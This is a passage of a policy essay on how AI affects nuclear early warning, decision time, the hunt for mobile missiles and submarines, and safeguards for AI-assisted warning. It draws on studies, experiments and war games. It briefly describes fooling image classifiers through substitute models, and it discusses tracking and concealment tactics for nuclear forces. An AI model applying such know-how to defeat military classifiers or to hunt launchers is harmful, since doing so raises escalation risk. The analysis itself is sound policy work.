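Faster satellite processing gives the president more time to consider a warning before it is confirmed, but not after. Faster radar processing leaves the total time for deliberation unchanged, but the president is well informed for more of it. Sending the order faster looks best in the table, but checks on outgoing orders may be worth the time they take. Blair describes an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

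Delays in reaching the president and advisers could also cancel out the time saved. Blair allows five minutes for notifying the president and connecting advisers, and reports that senior advisers have sometimes failed to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. If the president is asleep or the defence secretary is on an aircraft with a bad connection, the assessment will be ready 55 seconds earlier, but staff will still be trying to reach them.

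### The case that AI buys time

Earlier detection of ballistic missiles would add little decision time, since satellites already see the plume within about a minute. The gain could be much larger for cruise missiles. A subsonic cruise missile covers about 15 kilometres a minute, so software that picked one out of radar clutter 150 kilometres sooner would add ten minutes. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study required by Congress, warned that advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons could reduce decision time if sensors failed to give timely warning of them. It judged that reliable detection and tracking of these weapons was many years away.

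The more common argument is that AI might give leaders more time to respond by processing real-time data much faster, a possibility that Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) accept in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. The greatest benefit would come when the software helped officers reject a false alarm before they called the president, who would then have no decision to make. During the false alarm of June 1980, a diagnosis within seconds might have spared bomber crews from starting their engines.

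Earlier strategic warning could give leaders hours or days, far more time than faster processing could save. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of an adversary's preparations so that officials can develop options before any missile is in flight. They also argue that the US government has lost the vigilance it had in the Cold War, when watch staff followed the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day. Software is well suited to this monitoring. If it gave credible warning that an adversary was preparing to attack, the president and advisers could already be on a secure line when satellites detected a launch. That would save most of Blair's five minutes for convening them, but the earlier warning would also make them more likely to believe a false alarm.

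Chambers and colleagues consider three improvements most important: preparing advisers better, making forces and command systems able to survive an attack, and improving assessment both before missiles are launched and after they land. Faster processing of missile-warning data is not among the three, but the study does support new tools for showing the president what is happening. In 2019 the president would probably have learned of an attack by voice or video call, without the kind of visual aids that forecasters use to explain a hurricane. The Air Force was then leading work on a decision-support tool. Such a tool might help the president make better use of the seven minutes available without giving the president more time.

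### The case that AI takes time away

A government might use the time AI saves to make a faster response possible, rather than to give its leader longer to decide. For a state with very little warning, this could make matters worse. Suppose that a missile takes six minutes and 20 seconds to arrive, and that detecting it, convening leaders and launching a reply takes seven minutes. The leaders know that they cannot launch before it lands, so they do not have to decide whether to do so. If software cuts two minutes from the other steps, they have 80 seconds in which they could launch, and they come under pressure to decide that they did not face before.

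Su and colleagues describe how a state that fears falling behind in AI may doubt that its weapons would survive an attack, and may adopt launch on warning to preserve its deterrent. Its rival then has to worry about a mistaken launch and may speed up its own procedures. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, lists four ways in which military AI could destabilise deterrence. One is shorter decision times, which leave fewer opportunities to de-escalate.

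Conventional war also rushes decisions, and there is better evidence that AI speeds things up here. Agahi reports that AI significantly reduced the time American forces needed for targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so that war did not show how a nuclear-armed government would react, but a similar campaign against Russia or China would give warning officers many more explosions, drone flights and lost signals to interpret. SIPRI mentions several Ukrainian attacks with AI-enabled drones on Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. In each case Russian officers had to judge whether they were seeing part of the war in Ukraine or the start of an attack on Russia's nuclear forces.

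A hypothetical command centre that receives ten ambiguous events an hour and examines them one at a time can spend six minutes on each. If faster fighting raised the number to 40 an hour, it would have 90 seconds for each. Software that correctly dismissed three quarters of the events would restore the original six minutes, but software that dismissed only half would leave three. Leaders would therefore have less time for each event if AI sped up the fighting more than it sped up the sorting. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect AI both to accelerate escalation and to overwhelm decision-makers with information.

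Nearly all of this is argument rather than measurement. SIPRI tried a more concrete approach at a workshop in Stockholm on 22–23 September 2025. Diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, worked through three scenarios of military AI and nuclear escalation and discussed whether AI creates new risks or worsens existing ones. SIPRI said a publication would follow, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the workshop has not yet added public evidence on decision time.

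### Why launch plans matter

AI could give leaders more time to decide if the deadline stays the same and officials pass the saved time on to them, but it could leave them with less if states compete to react faster. Both possibilities matter most for a state that might fire before incoming warheads land, because the warheads' flight time sets the deadline only in that case.

SIPRI's June 2025 paper therefore treats Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes, as more exposed to AI-related haste than France, which has no launch-on-warning policy or capability. It also places China and India in the less exposed group, since both have no-first-use policies and typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. China may not stay in that group, because a state with a no-first-use policy can still plan to launch as soon as it believes another state has used nuclear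 weapons. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 repeated the no-first-use pledge while describing efforts to improve "strategic early warning" and "rapid response".

Even the United States does not have to decide within seven minutes. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have landed, and bombers begin attacking after eight to 12 hours. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* concludes that the submarines make a quick launch of land-based missiles unnecessary for deterrence. Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option of a quick launch because it complicates an attacker's plans, but agree that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. They expect strong pressure to launch only if a massive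 attack seemed likely to succeed.

Even with secure submarines, a president who expected to die within minutes, or to lose contact with the forces, might want to give an order while it was still possible. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on national leaders the most worrying threat in terms of decision time. A government can reduce the pressure to act quickly by making sure that a successor could take over and that orders would still get through. This would probably give a president more freedom to wait than any improvement in data processing.

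### How haste changes what people believe

Time pressure can change how leaders see a threat as well as how they respond to it. Chambers and colleagues write that the less time officials have, the harder it is to draw on varied sources and the more likely they are to use preplanned options. A plan written years earlier for a massive attack could then shape how they understand a smaller or stranger one. Slovic and Lin (2020) draw on psychological research to argue that fast, intuitive reactions serve people well in ordinary life but may be the worst way to make nuclear decisions.

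Experiments with ordinary choices support parts of this. In 1988 the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose between gambles on a computer that recorded which figures they looked at. Those with only 15 seconds read faster but looked at information more selectively, and they tended to compare the gambles one feature at a time instead of weighing each gamble as a whole. An officer who did the same might compare the number of missiles with the number expected in an attack and never ask whether the satellite was new.

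Haste also makes first impressions harder to change. In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund gave people favourable and unfavourable information about a job candidate in different orders. Those under time pressure gave more weight to whatever came first. Time pressure also kept people's numerical estimates closer to an initial figure. Both effects were larger when people expected others to evaluate their judgements, as any warning officer would.

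These participants faced low stakes and had no teams or training for the task, so the results cannot show how much better a president would judge with eight minutes than with seven. Tao's nuclear experiment did not test the effect of extra time, since everyone in it had the same 105 seconds. More time is not always better. McDermott (2026) expects AI and hypersonic missiles to increase time pressure, but also discusses biases, such as overconfidence, that more time would not necessarily correct. Chambers and colleagues write that a president who runs out of time may fail to act when acting would have prevented further nuclear strikes.

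The findings on first impressions matter most for a system that produces a confidence score within seconds. Officers would see this score first, several minutes before radar data could contradict it. The more hurried they were, the less a blank radar screen might change their minds.

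## How being watched by a rival's AI changes a state's fears

Missiles on trucks and in submarines give a government much of the confidence it needs to wait out an uncertain warning, because an attacker has to find them before it can destroy them. If a rival uses AI to search for these missiles, that confidence may weaken long before there is any warning of an attack. The search would support counterforce, which means attacking an adversary's nuclear weapons and command systems rather than its cities.

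### Following a launcher by satellite

A mobile launcher is a heavy lorry that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. In peacetime it usually stays in a garrison that satellites can photograph. After it leaves, a searcher needs images of a wide area to find it. Change-detection software compares each new image with older ones of the same place and marks differences, such as an open garage door or fresh tyre tracks. A classifier then labels each vehicle as a launcher or an ordinary lorry. Other software has to predict where the launcher will be when the next satellite passes or a weapon arrives, using road maps, the locations of bridges strong enough to carry it and the routes crews took in past exercises.

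Predicting where a mobile launcher will be is easier if satellites return often. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that the American company Planet has 21 small satellites that photograph a given place about six times a day, showing details half a metre across. Planet intends to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. Six evenly spaced visits leave gaps of four hours, in which a launcher averaging 40 kilometres an hour could travel up to 160 kilometres. With 30 visits, the gaps shrink to 48 minutes and the launcher could travel only 32 kilometres, so the area to search is 25 times smaller.

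Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which coincide in only about 30 per cent of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that such cameras could have seen all four at once in 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

Radar works at night and through cloud, and some radars can pick out moving vehicles by the frequency shift in their echoes. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could image a given area 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large satellites, so matching all 21 would take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost $10 billion to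 $21 billion.

A launcher also rarely travels alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that a launcher needs guards with their own vehicles, and that most countries keep the missile crew and the warhead crew separate for safety. All these people have to communicate. A rival could monitor their transmissions and follow their vehicles with drones, satellites or hacked security cameras. Software could combine many such traces even if none showed a missile.

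### What searchers have demonstrated

The individual sensors work, but nobody has publicly shown that software can use them to keep track of a nuclear-armed state's launchers while that state is trying to hide them. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon had a secret AI programme to find hidden nuclear missiles, but the programme's existence doesn't show that it works. In the best-known wartime search, during the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a single confirmed kill.

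In one publicly known failed test, the US Air Force used an experimental target-recognition program trained on sensor data showing a single missile from a slanting angle. When testers gave it data showing several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. This is another example of distribution shift, and the program also gave its users no sign that it was failing.

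Even an accurate program can produce many false targets when it searches ordinary traffic. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a classifier which mistook 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every true one. That ratio implies a million other vehicles for each launcher. A search confined to the roads around a known garrison might involve 10,000 vehicles per launcher, and the same classifier would then produce one false target for each true one. Good intelligence about where to look could therefore matter more than a better classifier.

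The hiding side can also make the search harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. In satellite images, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. Crews can use landlines instead of radios, or surround one real transmitter with hundreds of cheap decoys sending AI-written messages. Researchers have also fooled image classifiers without access to their code, by building a substitute program for the same task and testing altered images on it. Images that fool the substitute often fool the original too.

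A state may save its best tricks for war, so a rival cannot train its AI on them beforehand. In 1991 Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the Patriot defence system until engineers had made 11 changes to its software. An attacker trying to destroy every launcher in one strike would have no time for such changes.

### Listening for submarines

Light and radar waves travel only a short way through seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. A submarine's pumps and propeller produce faint, steady tones, which underwater microphones record along with waves, whales and merchant ships. Averaging many recordings reduces the random noise, so a steady tone stands out. A model trained on submarine recordings might recognise weaker or more complicated patterns, though a crew can respond by slowing down and making less noise.

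In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), the American political scientist Daryl Press expects hiding submarines to become steadily harder as algorithms train on more recordings and processors get faster. He adds that underwater drones can watch for submarines near or inside an adversary's waters. His forecast is reasonable, but it is not evidence that any navy can follow all of a rival's missile submarines at once.

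Some people expect radar satellites to find submarines by the waves they raise at the surface, but whether this works depends on the submarine's speed and depth. A fast, shallow submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves. Better image processing would not help in that case, because the image would contain no signal to recover.

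### How many launchers survive

Small changes in a searcher's success rate can make a large difference to the state being searched. Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and its rival finds and destroys each one independently with probability *p*. On average 100(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none does is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
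|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the chance of hitting a launcher from 90 to 99 per cent is difficult, because the attacker has to detect the launcher, identify it, track it until a weapon arrives and then hit it. If these four steps are equally reliable, each must succeed 97.4 per cent of the time for an overall rate of 90 per cent, and 99.75 per cent of the time for 99 per cent. Better software might improve the first three steps but would not make the weapon more reliable.

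The state with the launchers does not know *p*. If it wants ten launchers to survive on average, it needs 100 when *p* is 0.9 but 1,000 when *p* is 0.99. Building 900 launchers it doesn't need would waste a great deal of money, but stopping at 100 when *p* is 0.99 could leave it unable to retaliate at all. A government that considers having too few launchers a fatal mistake has reason to plan for 0.99 even if it thinks 0.9 more likely.

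The attacker has reason to assume the opposite. If *p* is really 0.9, about ten launchers will survive to fire back, and even at 0.99 there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will survive. Uncertainty about *p* can therefore deter an attack while also frightening the intended victim.

Assuming that the software finds or misses each launcher independently also favours the attacker, because a disguise that hides one launcher will probably hide others too. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a new disguise defeats the software completely, the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of facing all 100 launchers. But a rival that broke into the victim's communications network might learn the position of every launcher at once.

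### The dispute over second-strike capability

The best-known argument that second-strike capability is eroding is Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), which held that technological advances were undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Part of the argument is that missiles have become more accurate. Press calculates that two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance today, so an attack on 100 silos would have left about 21 intact then and would leave about four now. This improvement does not depend on AI. AI is relevant to the other part of the argument, that software can now find concealed and moving weapons in sensor data that once overwhelmed analysts.

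Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, reaches a very different conclusion in *The end of MAD?* (2025), which introduces a set of articles on mobile missiles, submarines, missile defence and command systems. MAD, or mutually assured destruction, means that each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Glaser concludes that American prospects of escaping it by destroying enough of a major rival's forces are "poor and declining". The economic reasoning, summarised in the blog post *Variable MADness*, is that modest spending on retaliatory forces can offset far larger spending on the means to attack them. Disguising a missile truck, for instance, costs much less than building a constellation of radar satellites.

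SIPRI also expects large, varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term. Even with AI, an attacker would need enough weapons to hit submarines, silo fields and several airbases, many of them hardened or far apart. But SIPRI cites Glaser on this point, and Fetter and Sankaran's article belongs to the collection that Glaser introduced, so the three should not count as independent confirmations.

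The case that nuclear retaliatory forces are becoming easier to destroy is weakest for submarines. In *Correspondence* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. Even if an attacker destroyed a state's missile silos and truck-mounted missiles, the state could still retaliate from submarines the attacker had not found.

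Some of the disagreement is about how much retaliation is enough. Some strategists think a fair chance of one missile surviving is enough to deter any sane attacker, while others want near certainty of a devastating reply. Press observes that almost every nuclear-armed state has demanded near certainty for its own forces. Glaser has the stronger case about the United States and Russia, since nothing public suggests that either could destroy 99 per cent of the other's hidden weapons. Press's most persuasive point, though narrower, is that even people who doubt AI's power to find weapons accept that it will make commanders less confident those weapons will survive.

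### Smaller arsenals

With 20 launchers instead of 100, the chance that none survives is 12 per cent when *p* is 0.9 and 82 per cent when it is 0.99. SIPRI therefore thinks that smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

Chinese analysts were studying the problem well before modern machine learning. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Li (2007) examined whether a proposed American system of radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 launchers. Li found that the launchers were not guaranteed to survive a nuclear attack, given the size of the American arsenal, but doubted that the satellites could track them persistently if China took fairly simple countermeasures. Neither government could be completely confident. The satellites were never built, and both sensors and software have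 improved since, so the study is better evidence of how a Chinese specialist reasoned than of how safe the launchers are now.

For years China accepted a small and vulnerable arsenal and, according to Press, said it did not need assured retaliation. It has since changed course. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) puts its arsenal at roughly 600 warheads, rising to about 1,500 by 2035. SIPRI thinks one likely reason is worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which will probably become more autonomous. SIPRI is inferring China's motive from outside, and a growing power might want more warheads for other reasons too.

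In India, Manpreet Sethi of the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies puts better intelligence and targeting first among the ways AI could unsettle deterrence. Sethi also warns that a state may overestimate the advantage AI gives it, and that its rival may adopt a riskier posture to avoid being disarmed. Sethi is writing about states in general and does not claim that India's own launchers are exposed. For Pakistan, SIPRI relies on the size and variety of the forces rather than on statements by Pakistani planners.

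North Korea's nuclear law of 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not mention AI, and "automatic" may refer to a standing order rather than a machine. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of surveillance in crises by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, suggests that if North Korea suspected the United States could track and destroy its mobile missiles, it might treat any American surveillance aircraft in its airspace as a threat to those missiles, whatever the aircraft's real mission.

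### Why the fear can exceed the capability

Satellites can count missile silos and photograph submarines in port, but they cannot show how good a rival's classifier is. The rival could install a much better one overnight without any change visible from outside. A launcher crew also does not learn that a rival has found it, because in peacetime no attack follows. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect uncertainty to grow in a similar way in the contest between secret weapons programmes and inspectors.

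Public claims do not show how well a rival's search software works. A general seeking funds or a company seeking contracts may exaggerate what it can do. They may also believe what they say, as users of the Air Force program might have believed its figure of 90 per cent. A government that found its software worked poorly would have little reason to admit it, since the rival's fear may be useful. If the software worked well, revealing the details would help the rival hide. A government may therefore stay silent in either case, and a cautious planner on the other side may assume that the software works. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* makes the general point that perceived vulnerability can be as destabilising as real vulnerability.

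The act of watching can also cause alarm. Hersman and colleagues note that armed and unarmed drones may look much alike, and that hacking a network to spy on it uses many of the same techniques as hacking it to disable it. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. The United States reportedly planned retaliatory strikes, which the president called off at the last minute. The episode shows how an uncrewed aircraft can bring two states close to fighting, although neither side was making a decision about nuclear weapons.

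Surveillance can also reassure a government by showing that its rival's bombers are parked and its rival's launchers are in their garages, which gives it less reason to fear an attack. Hersman and colleagues acknowledge this benefit, as do Fetter and Sankaran. It is greatest when both states are confident of surviving an attack, because then neither loses much by being seen.

### Precautions that resemble preparations

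A state that fears for its weapons has several ways to protect them. Most also change what its rival observes.

| Response | How it protects the weapons | What the rival's software might report |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersing launchers | The rival has more places to search | Launchers leaving their garrisons |
| Raising the alert level | Weapons can move or fire before an attack lands | More radio traffic and more crews on duty |
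| Building more warheads | More survive the same attack | A growing ability to strike first |
| Delegating launch authority | Officers can retaliate if leaders are dead | Unusual messages to field commanders |

Dispersal is the clearest example, since any sensible list of attack indicators includes launchers leaving their garrisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that launchers disperse before 90 per cent of attacks and on 1 per cent of other days. Seeing them disperse then multiplies the odds of an attack by 90. If the chance of an attack was one in 1,000, it rises to about 8 per cent.

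Now suppose that fear of AI surveillance has persuaded the state to disperse its launchers on 45 per cent of days in any crisis, as a precaution. The same sighting should then only double the odds of an attack, which leaves the chance at about 0.2 per cent. Software trained on the calmer years would still multiply the odds by 90. It would be wrong because the surveillance had changed the state's behaviour, and the analysts using the software might not know about the change.

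The rival may then feel pressure to act before the launchers get away. Fetter and Sankaran point out that software can create this pressure without following launchers on the road, just by detecting that they are about to leave, because the last good chance to destroy them may be while they are still in garrison. If the first state knows this, it has a reason to disperse them earlier, on weaker evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same movement towards hair-trigger alert, in which each government takes increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

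Confidence on the searching side adds to the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some groups of officers, officials and academics had a secret way to disable an opponent's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack. Having it did not make every group cautious, but how much it contributed to the attacks is unclear without the rate for groups that lacked it.

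Building warheads takes years, so it influences a rival's long-term estimates more than its reading of a single crisis. Leaders can delegate launch authority quickly, and this is much harder to see. The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its leaders with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground shaking and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. This kind of system lets leaders wait, since killing them no longer prevents retaliation. But a sensor fault combined with a broken communications link could leave the decision to an officer with very little information.

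### Satellites with two jobs

A state that fears satellite surveillance may want to destroy the satellites. Chinese and Russian analysts have described plans to degrade America's ability to track mobile targets and guide conventional weapons during a war. But some satellites also contribute to nuclear warning.

According to Hersman and colleagues, American early-warning satellites served only to detect nuclear missile launches until the mid-1980s. The Space-Based Infrared System that succeeded them also cues defences against conventional missiles and collects technical intelligence. Some Chinese experts have argued that in a conventional war China should consider acting against US early-warning satellites so that its regional missile strikes would get through. American officers could mistake this for an attempt to blind them before a nuclear attack. They would have less warning data than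 usual to judge by, because the satellites they had lost might have shown that no missiles were rising from Chinese silo fields.

AI could make such an attack easier to carry out and harder to interpret. In an example from SIPRI, an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces leads the victim to respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. A cyberattack may at first look like an ordinary malfunction, and software trained on ordinary malfunctions might classify it as one. Software tuned to be highly sensitive to sabotage might instead report every component failure as an attack.

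Large constellations of small satellites would make the loss of any one satellite less alarming. Fetter and Sankaran expect them to make warning and communications more resilient, because an attacker would have to destroy many satellites and the owner could launch replacements. However, such constellations could also carry the radars that search for mobile launchers. If one constellation both provided warning and searched for launchers, a rival would have a stronger reason to attack it, even though it would be harder to disable.

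### How automated launch systems affect the target of a threat

A state worried about losing its leaders or weapons might go further than delegation and let software launch its missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to a threat from a state that says it has done this. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there.

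Everyone first read a vague version of the warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

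The researchers surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 UK MPs in October 2024. Each member of the public read one of the two explicit versions, and the MPs read both in random order.

In the first survey, automation raised people's average estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by 12.3 percentage points. People also thought an accidental launch was more likely, by over 13 points. With automation, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent without it. But the automated version included a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In the second survey, which left that sentence out, automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

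| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, AI launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automating the threat did not significantly change the MPs' estimates of the chance of deliberate or accidental nuclear use. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten people in a sample of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They also suggest that MPs may have thought backing down from an automated threat would be easier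 to explain to voters. The survey did not test either explanation.

The experiment also told participants for certain that the system existed and was switched on, which a real government would find hard to establish. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a state is very unlikely to share the code, and that if automation frightens opponents, a state can gain by pretending to have it. They think that even a reasonable suspicion might be enough to make a government consider backing down. A survey that told participants there was, say, a 30 per cent chance that the system was real would test that better.

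## Safeguards for AI-assisted warning

A government can do little to show a rival how its warning software works, but it can do much to keep it from misleading its own officers and leaders. Nobody has tested the safeguards below in a real nuclear alert involving AI, so the evidence for them comes from past false alarms, ordinary software and laboratory experiments.

### Keeping evidence separate and traceable

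The first safeguard is to assess each kind of sensor separately before combining the results. One model would process infrared data and another radar data, and officers would see both results next to any fused score. They could then tell when the sensors disagreed or when a radar had dropped out. In 1979 and 1980, American officers rejected false warnings partly because they could check the sensors directly and found no missiles. Separate assessment can, however, miss a missile plume that is too faint for one sensor to detect but would show up in merged raw readings. A warning centre could still run a detector on the merged readings, provided it treated a detection that appeared only there as a reason to investigate further and not as confirmation.

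Two models can still share a fault, so developers would also have to train them separately, with different simulators and labels. Experience with ordinary software suggests that this would help but would not make their errors independent. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program, which used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Most versions were very reliable, but in a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more often than chance would explain. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Separate training also costs more, and developers would have to give up cheap sources of labels, such as using the satellite crew's verdict to label an old radar track.

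For intelligence reports, the equivalent safeguard is a permanent record of original sources, but allies are often reluctant to reveal theirs. One partial solution is to give each original report a random identifier and include it in every later summary. An ally could then share the identifier without revealing the source. But an agent who told the same story to two intelligence services would still appear as two sources.

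### Confidence scores and unfamiliar cases

A confidence score is calibrated if events with a score of 0.9 turn out to be real nine times in ten. Developers check this by grouping past events by score, counting how many in each group were real, and adjusting the scores to match. This corrects overconfidence where there are many cases, but it works least well for scores near certainty, where an error could do the most harm. Suppose software gives 100 tracks a score of 0.99, so about one should be false. If the correct score were 0.97, the risk of a false track would be three times higher, but there would still be about a one in five chance of finding no more than one false track among the 100.

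The software could also display the strength of the sensor evidence separately from any assumption about how likely an attack was beforehand. A screen might show that the infrared readings are 900 times as likely during an attack as without one. Commanders would then add their own judgement of the crisis, with less risk of counting the same intelligence twice. But a hurried reader could mistake "900 times as likely" for odds of 900 to 1 that an attack is under way, when in peacetime the chance might still be below one in 1,000.

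Developers can test how software handles distribution shift by removing every recording of one missile type from the training data and then testing the software on that type. Repeating this for each type gives a rough estimate of how well the software would handle the next unknown weapon. Such tests matter because software can fail on unfamiliar data without any sign of trouble, as the US Air Force's target-recognition program did. However, they probably overestimate the software's performance, because somebody has already recorded even the missile that was left out.

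Developers can also let the software label a track as unlike anything in its training data, instead of forcing it into a known category. If it did this for 2 per cent of the 6,500 potential missile events that American crews track each month, officers would have about four more tracks a day to examine. That seems like little extra work if it lets officers know when they should put little trust in a score.

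### What officers do before and after they see the score

Officers could record their own judgement before the software's score appears, which should weaken both automation bias and the pull of a first impression. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested similar designs in 2021 with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, ask for the advice or wait for it than when the AI gave its answer with an explanation. They also least liked the designs that worked best. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft had also answered first, and some still changed their answers to match wrong advice.

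A warning crew has only about three minutes for its assessment, so a 20-second pause would use a ninth of that time. A centre could avoid the pause by having one officer work without the AI's score while a colleague uses it, and then comparing their conclusions. This would take more staff and is feasible only for the few events that reach a conference.

Training should include cases in which the machine fails. In 2008 the psychologists Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey reported an experiment in which 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated control room. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. This fits the nuclear experiment in which one bad practice round removed most of the excess trust. Crews also need drills in which a surprising warning is correct, or they may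 learn to ignore the machine. Drills should run on separate computers, as NORAD learned in 1979.

Officers who disagree with the software should have to report it. The captain of USS Sides correctly judged that Iran Air Flight 655 was not a threat but did not pass this on. A warning conference could avoid this by routinely asking every sensor site whether it should be able to detect the missiles and whether it does. Operators whose radar showed nothing would then report that. Officers should not be able to block a warning by objecting to it, since a single mistaken objection could then suppress a real warning. Reporting dissent also does not always change the decision. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's nuclear programme, but the administration still went to war.

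### Asking the other side

A government suspected of launching an attack knows whether it did, and its messages do not depend on the other side's sensors or software. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their capitals in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. Since 1988 an agreement has also required them to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missiles. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement on ballistic missile tests in 2005, and China and Russia made one in 2009.

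A denial over a hotline is weak evidence, because an attacker would probably deny the attack too. If attackers issued denials 90 per cent of the time and innocent governments 99 per cent, a denial would lower the odds of an attack by only about a tenth. Reaching the right person may also take longer than the few minutes available. Hotlines are more useful earlier, when analysts are debating why bombers have moved, and for admitting accidents, but only if governments use them. After India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it took two days to acknowledge the mistake publicly, and Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately.

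Advance notice of a launch is much stronger evidence. If, to use invented numbers, a matching notice preceded 95 per cent of harmless launches and 1 per cent of attacks, a match would divide the odds of an attack by 95. An attacker could disguise a missile or two as an announced test, but not a salvo of hundreds from dozens of places.

However, a missing notice would multiply the estimated odds of an attack by about 20. If a government sends a notice but the radar crew never receives it, as happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995, the result can therefore be worse than having no notification system. To avoid this, notices should go straight to the warning centre, which should acknowledge them, and software should compare them with each new track.

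Exchanging warning data would be a better check, because another country's sensors and software are less likely to share the same fault. American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado over the new year of 2000, when both governments feared the date change would cause computer errors. Later that year Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Sharing data can reveal a country's blind spots to the other, and an attacker could supply false data, so the two governments would need to trust each other more than they do now.

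In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Officials could use it to compare how they test military software. That would be useful preparation, but it would not replace a direct line between warning centres that staff operate day and night.

### Fail-safe reviews and launch plans

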